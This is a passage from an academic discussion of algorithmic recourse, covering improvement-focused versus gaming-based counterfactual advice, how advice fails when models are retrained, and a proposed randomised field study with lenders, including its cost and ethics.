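A broader objection applies to cost functions that are the same for everyone and never change. Under an ordinary distance measure, earning $700 more a month has the same cost for someone who earns $8,000 as for someone who earns $1,200. The thesis also describes a hypothetical system that treats getting a degree as easier than changing jobs. If its users keep changing jobs instead, the system should revise its costs, which a fixed function doesn't allow.

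This is a good reason to collect behavioural data, although what people do also depends on what they want and know, as it does with costs learned from past changes.

The thesis tested its ideas about time on simulated loan data, where the advice depended heavily on the causal equations used. With equations from an earlier paper, a unit of effort spent on education had no effect on the credit score, while a unit spent on income raised it by 0.058. With the thesis's own equations, education had the larger effect (0.181 compared with 0.137). Applicants would therefore get opposite advice under the two models, and neither model is based on following real applicants over time.

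### Changing the decision or the outcome

Someone can reach the stated values and get the new decision without changing what the model is meant to predict. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, give the example of a hospital that admits visitors if a model predicts that they don't have Covid. A visitor with a cough could get in by taking cough drops but would be just as infectious. The researchers call this gaming and contrast it with improvement, such as getting vaccinated, which lowers the risk of having Covid.

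Ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse both aim only at the model's decision, so they may recommend either. Improvement-focused recourse looks for the cheapest action that makes the good outcome itself likely enough:

$$\min_{A} \; \text{cost}(A; x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(Y = 1 \text{ after } A \mid x) \geq \gamma$$

Here *Y* = 1 is the good outcome, such as being qualified for a job or repaying a loan, and *γ* is the required probability. Improvement usually leads to acceptance if the model recognises it. Suppose people's average score after acting equals *γ*, and the model accepts scores above *t*. Accepted people score at most 1 and the others at most *t*, so the share accepted must be at least

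$$\frac{\gamma - t}{1 - t}$$

With *γ* = 0.95 and *t* = 0.5, this is 90%. With *γ* = 0.75, the guarantee falls to 50%.

In one of their simulations, a model predicted programming skill from features such as a degree and activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse recommended only changes to the GitHub profile, such as adding more commits (recorded changes to code). These changes led the original model to predict that people were skilled, but made hardly anyone more skilled. Improvement-focused recourse recommended a degree or work experience, which took more effort.

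People would probably rate the GitHub advice as more actionable, since they could follow it in an afternoon. It may be the better advice for an applicant who only wants an interview, and the researchers accept that gaming can be justified when a model serves a questionable purpose. But in lending, gaming can also hurt the applicant. Someone who works overtime only for the months the lender checks may get a loan they can't repay.

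The method requires someone to know what causes the outcome, and the outcome has to be clear, which it often isn't in hiring. The method also doesn't help people challenge a decision. The researchers suggest additional explanations for someone whose predicted risk depends on their country of origin.

### When the model changes

Lenders and employers regularly retrain their models, and an action recommended under the old model may not lead to acceptance under the new one. In the same simulations, actions recommended by ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse were unlikely to lead to acceptance by other models trained on the same data with similar accuracy. Switching models made almost no difference to improvement-focused actions. An organisation could still promise to accept anyone who follows its advice, but if the advice is to game the model, that promise commits it to decisions it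 knows are wrong.

Advice can also stop working because too many people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of an employer whose model favours applicants who are active on GitHub. If rejected applicants start using tools that generate commits automatically, activity no longer indicates skill. The next model will give it no weight, and the people who followed the advice will be rejected again.

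Even advice about a real cause of the outcome can fail in this way. In one of their examples, half of all applicants have a degree. Of those, 55% are qualified and all are active on GitHub, so the model accepts them. Applicants without a degree are active only if they are qualified, and the model rejects the inactive ones. The employer advises the rejected applicants to get a degree. They do, and the degree makes them active on GitHub, but only about 18% become qualified.

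Suppose people who followed the advice make up 20% of the data for the next model. The original degree holders then make up 40% of the data (half of the remaining 80%), and the share of qualified people among everyone with a degree and an active profile is

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.55 + 0.2 \times 0.18}{0.4 + 0.2} \approx 0.43$$

This is below the 0.5 threshold, so the new model rejects them all, including people who had their degree from the start. Requiring the advice to give each person at least a 50% chance of improvement would have avoided this, because the chance was only 18%.

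Simulations compared acceptance rates under the original model with those under a model retrained on data, a third of which came from people who had acted on the advice. In a setting based on college grades, the acceptance rate dropped by nearly 80% after retraining for ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse. For improvement-focused recourse, it stayed the same in every setting tested.

These figures come from an unfavorable case. The researchers made gaming easier than improving, and everyone in the simulation followed the advice. If few real applicants act, the data will change much less. More people will follow advice that is easy to act on, so that advice is the most likely to undermine itself.

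### A study that would connect ratings with behaviour

To find out whether perceived actionability predicts behavioural actionability, researchers would have to follow real recipients. They could work with a lender and invite people whom it has just refused a small loan. Everyone would first say what they could change within six months. The researchers would then calculate two counterfactuals for each person, the nearest one and the nearest one within that person's limits, and randomly assign people to three groups:

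- The first group gets the lender's usual letter, which gives the reasons for the refusal.
- The second gets the same letter with the nearest counterfactual.
- The third gets the same letter with the counterfactual that respects their limits.

Only half of the people in the second and third groups, chosen at random, would rate the advice after reading it, because answering questions about a plan may make people more likely to carry it out.

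| Question | What to record | When |
|---|---|---|
| Do they think they can act? | Whether they could make the change within six months, and whether they would | After one week |
| Do they act? | Requests for more hours, job applications, changes to the loan amount | After one and three months |
| Do they reach the values? | Payslips and credit records | After six months |
| Does the decision change? | The decisions of the original model and the current model | After six months |
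| Does the outcome improve? | Missed loan payments, and everyone's debts and working hours | After 18 months |

Researchers should run both the original model and the current one on everyone's new data, including data from people who don't reapply. If only the original would approve someone, the advice failed because the model changed. If neither would, the person may not have reached the target, or a side effect may have cancelled out the improvement.

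Suppose that 40% of people who said they would earn $5,000 more do so, compared with 10% of those who said they wouldn't. The ratings predict behaviour, but the people who said yes may have had better jobs to begin with and might have got the raise without any advice. The group with the usual letter helps to check this. The researchers know which counterfactual each person in that group would have received, so they can count how many make the change without being told about it. If the share is the same as among people who received the advice, the advice had no effect and the ratings only predicted who would get a raise anyway.

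### Cost and ethics

Such a study needs far more people than a game. *For Better or Worse* (2023), a later Alien Zoo experiment, needed 40 people per group to detect a medium-sized effect. If 10% of people who get the usual letter would qualify for a loan within six months, and advice raises this to 15%, the researchers would need about 690 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need about 2,400 per group to distinguish two kinds of advice with success rates of 15% and 18%. Paying three groups of 690 people $20 for each of three surveys would cost about $124,000, not counting staff and the extra recruits needed to replace dropouts.

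Testing only whether ratings predict behaviour is much cheaper. About 200 people who all receive advice and rate it would be enough to detect a correlation of 0.2. Researchers could also start with changes that take days instead of months. For example, they could turn people down for a well-paid online task, tell them they would qualify after a 30-minute course, and record who takes the course.

Administrative records reduce the cost further and include people who ignore surveys. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) analyses a New York trial that could serve as a model, although it tested reminders rather than counterfactuals. In 2017 and 2018, the City University of New York and ideas42, a behavioural science organisation, worked with community college students who had not yet renewed their applications for federal financial aid. They randomly assigned students to receive either the usual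 emails alone or additional emails and text messages as well. The aim was to get more students to apply by the 30 June deadline, and researchers can check whether they did without asking about their intentions.

A trial with real loans could harm people. Someone might leave a job to study and then be refused again, so the researchers should exclude advice that is expensive or hard to reverse. The lender should also promise to honour the advice for the length of the study, even if it updates its model. The researchers can still record what the new model would have decided. They should choose changes likely to help people repay, such as borrowing less, so that the promise doesn't reward gaming.

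The group with the usual letter would miss out on possibly useful advice, but could receive it after six months. The second group raises a harder problem, because some members would get advice they have just said they can't follow. That group's letter should therefore present the change as one option and explain how to ask for another. Taking part must not affect anyone's chances of getting a loan, and the lender's underwriters must not see what people say about their limits.

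Venkatasubramanian and Alfano warned that the people who most need recourse may also have the least time, energy and money to act on it. These people may be the first to drop out of a long study, which would make the advice look more successful than it was. Researchers should pay participants for their time, include those who drop out in the analysis, and report results separately for people with low incomes or caring responsibilities. If these groups rated the advice as feasible but rarely managed to follow it, the average for all participants could hide the problem.
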